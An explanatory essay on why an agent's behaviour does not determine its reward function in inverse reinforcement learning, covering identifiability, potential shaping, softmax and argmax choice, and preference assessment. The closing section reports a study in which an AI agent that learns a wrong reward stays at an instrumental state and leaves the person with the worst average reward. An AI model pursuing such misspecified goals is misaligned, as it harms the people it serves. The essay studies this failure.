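# Why an agent's behaviour does not determine its values

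## Inferring values from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function from the behaviour. Economists study a closely related problem called revealed preference, using a buyer's purchases as evidence of what the buyer prefers. Researchers have applied inverse reinforcement learning to animal behaviour, robotics and driving.

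An agent's choices almost always fit more than one set of values. Two agents with different values can behave identically, and then no amount of observation can distinguish them.

### A robot and its charger

A robot in a corridor can illustrate most of the terms. The corridor has two cells, far and near, with a charger just past the near one. A state is the situation an agent is in when it chooses, so the robot can be in the states far, near or docked. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and this robot can either move one place toward the charger or stay put. Once docked, it stays docked, and nothing after that counts. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives the agent's action in each state. This robot's policy is to move in both cells.

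The reward function gives only the immediate payoff of a step. Suppose the designer assigned a reward of 1 to the step onto the charger and 0 to every other step. Moving from far to near then earns no immediate reward, so a robot that considered only immediate reward would have no reason to do it, even though it brings the robot closer to the charger. The robot needs a number that also takes future rewards into account. The usual method is discounting, which multiplies a reward by γ, a fixed number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The total is the first reward plus γ times the second plus γ² times the third, and so on.

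The state value V(s) is the expected total of present and discounted future reward from state s. The action value Q(s, a) is the same total for an agent that takes action a in s. For an agent that acts optimally from then on, the two fit together in a standard way, which Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, set out along with the rest of the basic theory:

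Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) among the available actions

With γ = 0.9, moving from near has a Q of 1. Staying in near has a Q of 0.9, because the robot can still dock on the next step, with the reward discounted once. So V(near) is 1. Moving from far has a Q of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and staying there has a Q of 0.81.

A choice rule then turns such numbers into behaviour. A score function assigns a number to each action available in each state, with higher numbers for preferred actions, and Q is one example. Under the argmax rule, the agent always takes an action with the highest score. Under the softmax rule, it takes each action with probability proportional to exp(score / temperature), so it favours actions with higher scores but sometimes takes others. In the near cell, the scores are 1 and 0.9. The robot moves about 52% of the time at a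 temperature of 1, about 73% at 0.1, and almost always at 0.01. As the temperature approaches zero, the softmax rule becomes the argmax rule. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) describes softmax choice over Q-values as the standard model of an expert who acts approximately optimally. Its formula uses a rationality coefficient, which is one divided by the temperature.

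### What a perfect record leaves open

An observer might fail to learn the robot's reward function simply because they have seen too little of its behaviour. Someone who has watched three runs can't distinguish a robot that always moves from one that moves nine times in ten. Watching more runs solves this problem. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives the obvious procedure, which is to calculate, for each state, the share of visits on which the agent took each action. If the agent keeps returning to every state, those shares converge on the probabilities in its policy.

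The other obstacle remains even with unlimited data. A quantity is identifiable from some kind of data if any two different values of it would, in the long run, produce different data. Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they predict the same data no matter how much an observer collects, and the quantity on which they differ is then not identifiable. Bajgar and colleagues distinguish the two obstacles, noting that many reward functions explain a given behaviour equally well even in the limit of many demonstrations, and that a limited set of demonstrations adds further uncertainty.

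The second obstacle remains even when the observer knows the whole policy. In the corridor, the policy leaves quite a lot undetermined. For example, it also fits a rival to the designer's reward function that gives a penalty of 1 for every step the robot takes in the corridor and no reward for docking. The Q-values under the two functions are very different.

| State and action | Q with a reward of 1 for docking | Q with a cost of 1 per step |
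|---|---|---|
| far, move | 0.9 | −1.9 |
| far, stay | 0.81 | −2.71 |
| near, move | 1 | −1 |
| near, stay | 0.9 | −1.9 |

Moving scores highest in both cells under both functions, so a robot that always picks the highest-scoring action has the same policy with either function. One robot moves to reach the charger and the other moves to get away from the corridor, but a million recorded runs would not show which function a robot has.

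A softmax robot's choices reveal more about its rewards, because their probabilities depend on the size of the gap between scores as well as its direction. At a known temperature of 0.1, the robot with the docking reward stays in the near cell about a quarter of the time, while the robot with the step cost almost never does. This narrows the possible rewards but does not determine them. Cao and colleagues count the unknowns for closely related agents, whose long-run values include a bonus for acting randomly. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. In the corridor (leaving out the docked state, where nothing counts), there are four rewards and two independent probabilities, so the policy leaves two numbers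 free even when the temperature and discount are known.

Some of the remaining ambiguity about an agent's rewards is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that two functions are equivalent exactly when one is the other multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states therefore describe the same incentives, and an observer need not choose between them. An observer can reasonably hope to identify the reward function up to a class, meaning to determine it except for a stated set of changes that leave the observed behaviour the same.

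Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity representational. They call ambiguity experimental when the observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions that really differ, as in the corridor. Experimental ambiguity shrinks when the observer can watch the agent in other environments, and it can vanish under generous assumptions about which environments are available. Non-identifiability always depends on the kind of data and on assumptions about how the agent chooses, so it is not a permanent fact about the agent.

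### From control theory to machine learning

The question is older than machine learning. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) took the rule by which a controller steers a machine and asked for the full set of performance measures under which that rule would be optimal. He solved the problem for cases where the machine and the rule are linear, the loss is quadratic and there is only one variable to control. Cao and colleagues credit Kalman with the lesson that, if an agent simply maximises, we can infer little from its observed actions except that they have the highest Q-values. Other actions may have equally high Q-values. Cao and colleagues also trace work in 1970s economics that sought to recover utilities from observed decisions, at first for one-off choices and then, with Thomas Sargent's 1978 study of labour demand, for choices that unfold over time.

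Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning with a three-page extended abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). As Adams and colleagues summarise it, an observer must determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given the agent's behaviour over time and in varying circumstances, measurements of the information that reaches the agent, and a model of the environment. Russell offered no algorithm. Observing the agent in varying circumstances gives much better evidence of its reward function than observing one policy in one fixed setting.

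The first algorithms came two years later, in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. When reward depends only on the state, these functions must satisfy a set of linear inequalities: in every state, the Q-value of the observed action must be at least as high as that of each alternative. A whole region of reward functions satisfies these inequalities, always including the one that assigns zero to every state. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. Their remedy was a heuristic that selects a reward function under which the observed policy beats its competitors by as wide a margin as possible. This makes the problem solvable but adds no evidence about the agent, whose real reward function could just as well favour its policy by a narrow margin.

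Later methods that track uncertainty make this ambiguity more explicit, but they cannot remove it either. Bajgar and colleagues start from a prior probability distribution over reward functions and update it on the demonstrations. If two reward functions give the demonstrations exactly the same probability, then by Bayes' theorem the odds between them stay the same as in the prior, however many demonstrations there are.

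### Copying an agent and predicting it

This ambiguity does not matter for some purposes. Someone who wants a second robot to do what the first one does, in the same corridor, needs only the policy. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) present an algorithm that searches for a reward function as an intermediate step. They show that the resulting policy performs close to the expert's, measured by the expert's own reward function, even though the algorithm may never find that function. Skalse and Abate (2024) make a similar distinction in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inferred preferences can be wrong and still be useful for imitation, but someone who wants to understand an agent's motives needs the right ones.

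The difference shows once the setting changes. Suppose a trapdoor is added under the far cell, so that a robot that stays there drops out of the corridor for good and receives no further rewards or costs. After the robot has learned about the trapdoor, its choice depends on which reward function it has. With the docking reward, staying is now worth 0 and moving is still worth 0.9, so the robot moves towards its charger as before. With the step cost, staying is worth −1, because the robot incurs the cost only once before it drops out, while moving is still worth −1.9, so the robot stays. An observer who had only copied the old policy would wrongly predict that the robot with the step cost moves too.

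Economists know this as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules shift when government policy shifts, so patterns fitted to past behaviour are unreliable for predicting the effects of a reform. Cao and colleagues give this as the reason to look for the specific rewards an agent faces, rather than any rewards that reproduce its behaviour. Adams and colleagues make the related point that a policy is tied to the dynamics of its environment, while a reward function carries over to new dynamics. They cite a 2013 comparison by Bilal Piot and colleagues, in which direct imitation did better when rewards were complicated and the dynamics stayed fixed, but methods that first inferred a reward did better once the dynamics changed. However, a reward that fits all the old data can still give the wrong prediction in a new environment, as happens when an observer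 credits the second robot with the docking reward and applies it to the new corridor.

### Three claims about values

"The robot has values" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them is often no evidence against the others.

A specific-value claim attributes one particular value function to an agent, for example that the robot values reaching its charger or that a game-playing program values coins. A value-form claim is the weaker claim that the agent's choices over a stated domain can be described as following some score function under a stated choice rule. The function need not be unique, and nothing inside the agent need store it. For the robot, a value-form claim might be that in the far and near cells it chooses as an argmax agent would under some reward function with a discount of 0.9.

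The third claim, about mechanism, is that the robot's controller, perhaps a neural network, computes such a function and picks actions by comparing the results. This doesn't follow from the value-form claim. A controller that consists of two lines, "in far, move" and "in near, move", has exactly the same policy as a robot that calculates Q-values, but does not calculate them.

The specific-value claim has the form "the function is f", and the value-form claim has the form "there is a function that fits". There are two ways to challenge the specific-value claim. One is to produce a rival function that fits the same behaviour equally well, as the step cost does in the original corridor. The robot may still have the docking reward, but its behaviour gives no reason to prefer that function. The other is to find behaviour that doesn't fit the specific function, such as the robot waiting on the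 trapdoor. Neither challenge refutes the value-form claim, because in both cases the step cost is a function that fits.

Refuting the value-form claim would require finding choices that no permitted score function can produce under the stated rule. How hard that is depends on which functions the claim permits. For example, a function that scores every action equally is compatible with any choice under an argmax rule, because every action ties for the highest score.

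Behaviour can leave values open at several points: in the scores, in the rewards behind them, in the agent's randomness, beliefs or decision rule, and in whatever the record omits. A case of any of these kinds is complete when it supplies five things, which the corridor already has:

1. The observed data: the robot moves in both cells, every time.
2. At least two value functions that fit the data: the docking reward and the step cost.
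3. The strongest tempting interpretation that fails: that the robot values reaching its charger.
4. The weaker claim that survives: in these two cells, the robot chooses as if it were maximising some discounted reward.
5. An observation that would separate the candidates: what the robot does in the far cell once it has learned about the trapdoor.

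## Different scores that select the same action

In the corridor, much of the ambiguity came from rewards that arrive later. But scores are ambiguous even in a single decision with no later consequences. Suppose an agent can take an apple, a biscuit or a carrot, and always takes the apple. The observer knows that the agent follows the argmax rule. At least three score functions fit this record.

| Score function | Apple | Biscuit | Carrot |
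|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | −5 | 2.9 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two functions score the apple highest but rank the other two foods in opposite orders. The carrot is the worst option under the first function and almost as good as the apple under the second. An agent with the third function is indifferent among all three foods, so it needs a tie-break, a rule for choosing among actions with equal scores. If the tie-break is alphabetical order, this agent also takes the apple every time.

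The record supports only the claim that the apple scores at least as high as each of the other two foods. It does not justify choosing one of these functions and reading its numbers as the agent's degrees of preference. Read that way, the first function would mean that the agent likes the apple a little more than the biscuit and much more than the carrot.

An algorithm that outputs a single scoring function can make an agent's behaviour seem to reveal more about its values than it does. If scores had to lie between 0 and 1, Ng and Russell's widest-margin heuristic would give the apple 1 and both other foods 0. Those zeros come from the heuristic, so they aren't evidence that the agent places no value on biscuits or carrots.

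### Score changes that keep the choice

A function is strictly increasing if a larger input always gives a larger output. Doubling, adding 10 and cubing are examples. Applying such a function to all the scores in a state never changes which action an argmax agent chooses.

To see why, let q(a) be the score of action a in some state, and let a* be an action with the highest score. Any other available action b falls under one of two cases:

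- If q(b) = q(a*), then g(q(b)) = g(q(a*)), so b still ties with a*.
- If q(b) < q(a*), then g(q(b)) < g(q(a*)), so b still scores lower than a*.

The set of best actions is therefore the same before and after the change. If several actions tie, the same ones tie afterwards, and the same tie-break picks the same action. The proof never mentions any other state, so an observer could cube the scores in one state, double them in the next and leave a third alone, and the agent would behave as before in all of them. (This holds for the final scores that the agent compares. Cubing the immediate rewards in a problem with several steps can change what the agent does.)

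A change to the scores can preserve the choice without being strictly increasing. No strictly increasing change turns the first function in the table into the second, because the biscuit and the carrot swap places. The choice stays the same as long as the same actions remain on top, however the scores below them change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for sequential problems. One can assign any new value to each state, provided that the best actions reach that value exactly and every other action falls short of it by any amount.

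### What one choice leaves out

An observer who sees only that the agent took the apple learns nothing about how the agent ranks the other foods. With three foods, two strict rankings put the apple first, and with six foods, 120 do.

The observer also learns nothing about how strongly the agent prefers the apple. The apple scores 1 more than the next-best option under the first function and 0.1 more under the second, and multiplying either function by a thousand would multiply that difference by a thousand.

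The choices also don't show which decisions matter more to the agent. Suppose that in another state it can either leave a burning building or stay inside, and it leaves. Scores of 1 for leaving and 0 for staying fit this choice, and so do scores of 1,000,000 and 0. Compared with the snack scores, the first pair implies that the fire matters less than the choice between an apple and a carrot. An observer could rescale the scores in every state to run from 0 to 1, but that would make every decision equally important by convention.

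Behaviour also doesn't determine the absolute level of the scores. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant to every state value leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With a discount factor of 0.99, a program could overestimate every state value by 100 and still choose optimally, and the two sides of the equation that defines those values would differ by only 1. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), a softmax policy depends only on differences between the scores of actions in the same state, so adding the same amount to all of those scores doesn't change the policy.

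### Three sources of ambiguity

Amin and Singh list three sources of ambiguity, the first two representational and the third experimental:

1. A constant reward makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour.
2. Some arithmetic changes, such as rescaling, never affect behaviour.
3. Two reward functions that really differ may both fit the behaviour.

All three cases occur in the snack example if each food's score is the immediate reward for taking it. The scores (1, 1, 1) are constant, and the scores (6, 4, 0) are the first function in different units. The first and second functions differ in more than their units, but the choice of an apple can't show which one the agent has.

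The constant reward is the hardest of these to exclude, because no series of experiments can do it. An indifferent agent may do anything, including exactly what an agent with real preferences would do. A method guaranteed to recognise indifferent agents would therefore misjudge some agents that do care. Amin and Singh define success as recovering the reward function, up to a choice of units and zero point, whenever that function is not constant. When it is constant, the algorithm may output anything. They remark that observers usually believe the agent is not indifferent, which is a sensible working assumption but does not come from the data.

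When an agent acts over many steps, adding a constant to every reward needs more care than rescaling the rewards. If the agent can end an episode early, a positive constant may lead it to stay longer to collect the extra reward at each step. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel choices, describes constant shifts as harmless only if the episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled.

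Amin and Singh illustrate the third source with a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a cell x. Only x might be rewarding, or another cell, y, might carry a smaller reward that the agent collects whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Moving the walls distinguishes these explanations. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

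This kind of ambiguity can cause large errors. Amin and Singh simulated 100-cell mazes with a top reward of 10 and applied the margin heuristic to single mazes, trying 100 random mazes and a range of settings. Even with the best combination of maze and settings, the inferred reward of some cell was off by more than 5 on average.

### Why ties make the surviving claim weak

We can conclude only that the apple scores at least as high as each alternative. This hardly constrains anything, because it allows ties. If every food had the same score, a suitable tie-breaking rule could account for any choices the agent made, even a different food each day.

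Ruling out ties excludes only inconsistent choices. An agent whose unique best action is the apple can't take the carrot tomorrow in the same state. But any consistent choices can still be explained by a reward function, which Cao and colleagues construct by assigning any positive reward to the chosen action in each state and zero to every other action.

Ties are hard to rule out because the reward functions and environments that people design are often full of symmetries. A robot that has to go two cells up and two cells right on an open grid, for example, has six equally short paths. Rawat and Rust note that an optimal agent generically has a unique best action, but this means, roughly, that exact ties are rare among all possible reward functions, not necessarily among the ones people design. An observer who knows how the agent breaks ties may still be able to rule them out. Skalse and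 colleagues define a maximally supportive optimal policy as one that takes every optimal action with some positive probability. If the snack agent is known to have such a policy, its unbroken run of apples shows that the apple is strictly best.

An observer without that knowledge could make the carrot more attractive by adding a grape. Suppose the grape is worth 0.05 to the agent and its score is added to the carrot's. The carrot and grape are then worth 1.05 to an agent with the third function, so it immediately switches to them from the apple. An agent with either of the other functions keeps taking the apple. However, an agent that was also indifferent to grapes might keep taking the apple, so this test can't exclude complete indifference.

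### Removing the winner

We can also learn more by taking the apple away and letting the agent choose again. An agent with the first function then takes the biscuit, and one with the second takes the carrot. Repeating this until one option is left gives a full ranking, which takes five choices for six options. This method relies on the scores staying the same as options are removed.

Behaviour analysts use this procedure to find out what a person likes, often to use as a reinforcer, which is something that makes a behaviour more frequent when it follows that behaviour. *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia* describes a typical session. The researchers put six items on a table, asked the participant to choose one and let them have it for 30 seconds. They then took that item away, moved the leftmost remaining item to the far right and asked again,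 repeating this until the participant had chosen all six.

*Evaluation of a multiple-stimulus presentation format for assessing reinforcer preferences* (DeLeon and Iwata, 1996) compared this procedure, which removes each chosen item before the next round, with two others in seven participants. One put the chosen item back before the next round, and the other presented items in pairs. Removing chosen items produced rankings that correlated moderately to highly with those from pairs, in less than half the time. Some items that participants never chose when earlier choices were put back, but did choose in the other two procedures, worked as reinforcers. An observer who assumed that participants didn't value the items they never chose would have been wrong about those items.

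Changing the items' positions also guards against tie-breaks that depend on position. An indifferent person who always takes the leftmost item would seem to have a favourite if the items never moved. *The effect of magnitude on the displacement of leisure items* presented every pair of items twice, once with each item on the left, so someone who always reached left would take each item once. This wouldn't catch a tie-break that depends on the items themselves. An indifferent agent that goes by alphabetical order takes the apple, then the biscuit, then the carrot, wherever they are on the table, like an agent with the first function.

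The procedure doesn't always produce a clear ranking. In one case in *Toward Maximizing Assessment Efficiency*, clinicians twice offered a client six items, removing each item after she chose it, and found no clear order of preference. They then had her choose between pairs of items 30 times, which produced a ranking with bubbles first and a book last. With only two rounds in the first procedure, near-ties, chance or a change in what she wanted after playing with an item could all have obscured the order.

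### From order to size

A full ranking still doesn't measure the size of a preference. It rules out the second function if the agent takes the biscuit after the apple, but it can't distinguish (3, 2, 0) from its cubes, (27, 8, 0). Economists call scores ordinal if only their order matters, and cardinal if the relative sizes of the gaps do too. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons between courses of action give only ordinal information, though some patterns of error can reveal more.

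An agent's choices between gambles can reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between its scores, provided that it values a gamble at its expected score. Scores of (3, 2, 0) and (27, 8, 0) for an apple, a biscuit and a carrot lead to the same choices between the foods, but they can lead to different choices when the agent is offered either a biscuit for certain or a coin toss between an apple and a carrot. Under (3, 2, 0), the toss is worth 1.5 and the biscuit 2, so the agent takes the biscuit. Under (27, 8, 0), the toss is worth 13.5 and the biscuit 8, so the agent takes the toss.

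Amin and Singh build an algorithm on this idea for an experimenter who can arrange the agent's environment at will. It first finds the best and worst outcomes by having the agent choose between pairs. It then has the agent choose between each remaining outcome and a gamble on the best and the worst, adjusting the odds to find where the agent switches. For the biscuit, the agent switches at a one-in-three chance of the carrot under (3, 2, 0), and at about a 70% chance under (27, 8, 0). Each choice halves the possible range for the switching point, so ten choices locate it to within about a thousandth.

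The method also puts outcomes from different situations on a common scale, because it compares every outcome with the same best and worst ones. Separate choices within each situation could not do this. Amin and Singh themselves consider it unrealistic that an observer could control an agent's environment as completely as the method requires.

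## Immediate reward and long-run value

In the snack example, the agent's choice of food had no later effects. Usually an action also affects what the agent can do next, so its Q-value combines the immediate reward with the discounted value of the next state. At best, choices reveal the differences between Q-values, which mix immediate reward with future value. Cao and colleagues describe separating immediate reward from future value as the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning.

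### Rewards add up

Applying a strictly increasing function to an argmax agent's scores does not change its choice, but applying one to its rewards can, because the agent adds up rewards before comparing options. Suppose one route gives a reward of 3 once and another gives a reward of 2 twice, with no discounting. The agent chooses the second route, because its total is 4 rather than 3. If we square every reward, the first route gives 9 and the second gives 4 twice, for a total of 8, so the agent chooses the first. Squaring keeps the individual rewards in the same order but reverses the order of the totals. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the choice, because every total changes in the same proportion.

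Rewards have an ambiguity that one-off scores lack, because a payoff can move from one step to another without affecting any comparison the agent makes. Rewards are therefore not necessarily easier to infer than scores, even though fewer changes to rewards are harmless.

### Potential shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this ambiguity in 1999. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and set it to zero in states where the episode is over. Potential shaping then changes the reward for a step from s to s′ like this:

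new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains γΦ(s′) as it enters a state and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves that state one step later. Seen from the earlier step, the later loss is discounted by γ, so the two cancel. For a path that starts in s₀, the discounted changes are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, and the last term shrinks to zero as the path gets longer. The total therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. The Q-value of every action in a state s changes by the same amount, −Φ(s), so neither an argmax agent nor a softmax agent changes its policy.

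The two reward functions in the corridor are related in this way. Raising the docking reward from 1 to 9 doesn't change what an argmax robot does. Suppose both corridor cells then have a potential of 10 and the docked state has a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, a step that ends in either cell earns 0 + 9 − 10 = −1, and the step onto the charger earns 9 + 0 − 10 = −1. Every step therefore earns −1, as it does under the other reward function.

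As Cao and colleagues note, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Yet the trapdoor made the two robots behave differently, because the shaping term depends on the next state. Staying in the far cell used to lead back to the far cell, which gives a shaping term of −1. Once staying there leads out of the corridor, to a state with a potential of 0, the term should be −10. A robot that lost 10 for dropping out would move towards its charger, as the robot with the docking reward does. The robot with the step penalty still loses only 1, so it stays. Shaping is harmless if the term is recalculated for the new environment, but a reward fixed to a state and an action keeps the old term.

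### All the rewards that fit a softmax policy

For a softmax agent, Cao and colleagues found every reward function that produces a given policy. The agents they study receive a bonus at each step, on top of their reward, equal to λ times the entropy of their policy in the current state. Entropy measures how random a choice is. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if it takes all of them equally often. The best policy for such an agent is a softmax over its Q-values with temperature λ, where the value of a state is

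V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

with the sum running over the available actions. This is a smoothed version of the largest Q-value. The softmax policy then takes a simple form, π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and writing Q as immediate reward plus discounted future value gives

λ log π(a|s) = f(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

where f is the reward function and E is the average over possible next states. Rearranging this for f gives the formula in their first theorem:

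f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s)

An observer who knows the policy, the discount factor, the dynamics and λ can calculate the first term but not v. The theorem shows that every choice of v gives a reward function that produces exactly this policy.

To see why, we can choose any v and calculate f from the formula. If v is the agent's value function, each Q-value must be f(s, a) + γE[v(s′)], which equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Putting these Q-values into the equation for V(s) gives v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s). The probabilities add up to 1, so the second term is zero and v satisfies the equation. No other function does. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that calculating new values from old ones with this equation shrinks the largest difference between any two candidates to at most γ times its previous size. Two different solutions would stay unchanged, so the difference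 between them could not shrink.

The part of the formula that contains v is potential shaping with Φ = −v. A softmax policy therefore determines an agent's rewards only up to potential shaping, and the n free numbers counted earlier are the values v(s).

Economists usually explain random-looking choices differently, by assuming that the agent always takes the best option but that each option's payoff includes a random shock only the agent can see. Kang proves that when these shocks follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, this agent has the same policy as one with an entropy bonus, so the theorem applies to both.

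### A two-state example

Suppose an agent is always in one of two rooms, A or B, and at each step it can stay or move to the other room. The observer knows that γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. From a very long record of the agent's behaviour, the observer also knows its policy, which is to move from A with probability 0.75 and stay in B with probability 0.75.

The simplest choice is v = 0 in both rooms, which makes each reward the logarithm of a probability. Another is v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 2. The reward for moving from A is then log 0.75 − 0.5 × 2 + 0, or about −1.29. A third choice makes the reward for staying zero in both rooms.

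| State and action | v = 0 | v(A) = 0, v(B) = 2 | Staying earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| A, move | −0.29 | −1.29 | 2.20 |
| B, stay | −0.29 | 0.71 | 0 |
| B, move | −1.39 | 0.61 | −2.20 |

All three agents move from A three times out of four, but their rewards are quite different when read as motives. The first agent likes moving when it is in A and staying when it is in B, and has no other reason to do either. The second gets about 2 more reward per step in B than in A, and hardly cares which action it takes once it is there. The third is rewarded for each trip to B and penalized for each trip back.

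The policy shows only that the agent chooses as if it were maximising some discounted reward plus the entropy bonus. It doesn't show that the agent likes being in B, because the first reward function gives the same reward for moving from A as for staying in B.

Changing how much the agent cares about the future would distinguish between the candidates. The table below shows how often each agent would move from A if its discount factor changed but its rewards stayed the same. Each agent would stay in B just as often as it would move from A.

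| Discount factor | v = 0 | v(A) = 0, v(B) = 2 | Staying earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 52% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 87% | 55% |

At a discount factor of 0, only immediate rewards count. The second agent's immediate reward for moving from A is barely higher than its reward for staying, so it chooses almost at random. It had been moving mainly for the rewards it would get after reaching B.

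### Using the policy as the reward

The first agent would behave the same way whatever the discount factor and wherever the doors led. Its rewards are the logarithms of its own choice probabilities, so every state has a value of zero and the agent has no reason to prefer one future to another. Any softmax policy can be explained this way, as the behaviour of a completely short-sighted agent that likes each action to the degree that it tends to take it.

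Some methods come close to assuming that an agent is short-sighted, though few observers would believe this about a real agent. Cao and colleagues point out that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, often models the probability of a whole path as proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Compared with their own softmax agents, this amounts to treating the value function as constant, and so tacitly assuming that the agent is short-sighted.

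The log-policy reward still gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves, provided that the discount factor and dynamics stay the same. In the two-room example, staying in B forever is worth −0.58 under the first reward function and 1.42 under the second. Moving to A and remaining there is worth −2.77 under the first and −0.77 under the second. The first plan is better than the second by 2.20 in both cases, and the third reward function gives the same gap. An observer can therefore work out how much better one plan is than another for this agent without knowing its reward function. If the discount factor or dynamics change, the candidate reward functions generally give different gaps.

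An observer who needs a single reward function has to add an assumption. The third column of the table assumes that staying earns nothing. Economists often fix the reward of one action in this way, which can be reasonable when the action really means doing nothing and going without. *Efficient Inference* shows that fixing an action's reward in every state, or fixing the average reward under some reference policy, always selects exactly one reward function. That function will be wrong if the assumption is false. For example, if moving is the action that earns nothing, the third column gives the wrong rewards and the wrong forecast for a new discount factor.

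Another common assumption is that rewards depend on the room and not on the action. In the example, this makes B worth 2.20 more per step than A and leaves only a constant undetermined. Unlike the previous assumption, this one can conflict with the data. If the agent moved from A 75% of the time but stayed in B only 60% of the time, no reward function that depends only on the room would fit. A good fit doesn't confirm the assumption, since reward functions that depend on the action fit too.

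Even rewards that depend only on the state can remain ambiguous. Suppose an agent alternates between morning and evening states at every step. Adding 1 to every morning reward and subtracting 1/γ from every evening reward doesn't change its choices, because each morning's gain cancels the discounted loss that follows. For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. A and B are linked because an agent in A can stay there or go to B, but no morning state is linked to an evening state.

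### Agents that always choose the best action

The ambiguity is larger for an argmax agent, because its choices don't show how far the other actions fall short.

If the observer can tell which actions are optimal, the condition that Skalse and colleagues give for sequential problems describes every reward function that fits. For some choice of state values Ψ(s), it requires that

expected reward + γE[Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

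for every action, with equality for the optimal actions and no others. They call a change from one such function to another an optimality-preserving transformation. Potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number are special cases.

Suppose an agent in the two rooms always moves from A and always stays in B. If Ψ is zero in both rooms, those two actions earn 0 and the other two can earn any negative amount. Staying in A could earn −0.001 or −1,000. These are different preferences, and a small change to the rooms would reveal the difference. If moving out of A earned −1 instead of 0, an agent that earns −0.001 per step by staying would stay, while one that earns −1,000 would leave.

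The behaviour of a softmax agent with known λ leaves only v(A) and v(B) undetermined. An argmax agent's behaviour also leaves the two shortfalls undetermined, so all four rewards can vary as long as they satisfy the inequalities. The difference comes from the assumption about how the agent makes mistakes. An observer who wrongly assumes softmax choice will get a narrower set of reward functions that may not include the true one.

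### Means treated as ends

The same ambiguity arises with human choices. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Eating vegetables is a terminal goal in the first case, meaning she wants it for its own sake, and an instrumental goal in the second, meaning she pursues it as a means to something else. The assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. Offering her ice cream that she knows is just as healthy would help the assistant tell the two cases apart.

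Marklund and colleagues show that confusing the two can do serious damage. Their example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives a reward of 0 and can try to move to the instrumental goal, but succeeds only with a small probability ε. The instrumental goal gives a reward of −1 per step, and the agent can stay there or continue to the terminal goal. The terminal goal gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

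Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves spends about 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the reward function it learns is right except that it assigns 5 to the instrumental goal. Under that function, staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step, while going round the loop earns about 1. The agent therefore stays, and the person's true average reward is −1, the lowest possible.

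They prove a more general result for this example, when the learned reward mixes true reward and long-run value. However small the share of long-run value, the agent ends up staying at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

Potential shaping also rewards an agent for reaching promising states, but it doesn't cause this problem, because it subtracts the bonus when the agent leaves. An agent that stays put gains γΦ(s) and loses Φ(s) at each step, so it can't increase its total reward by waiting in a state with positive potential. Adding a state's long-run value to its reward leaves out the subtraction, so the agent can collect the same bonus again and again.

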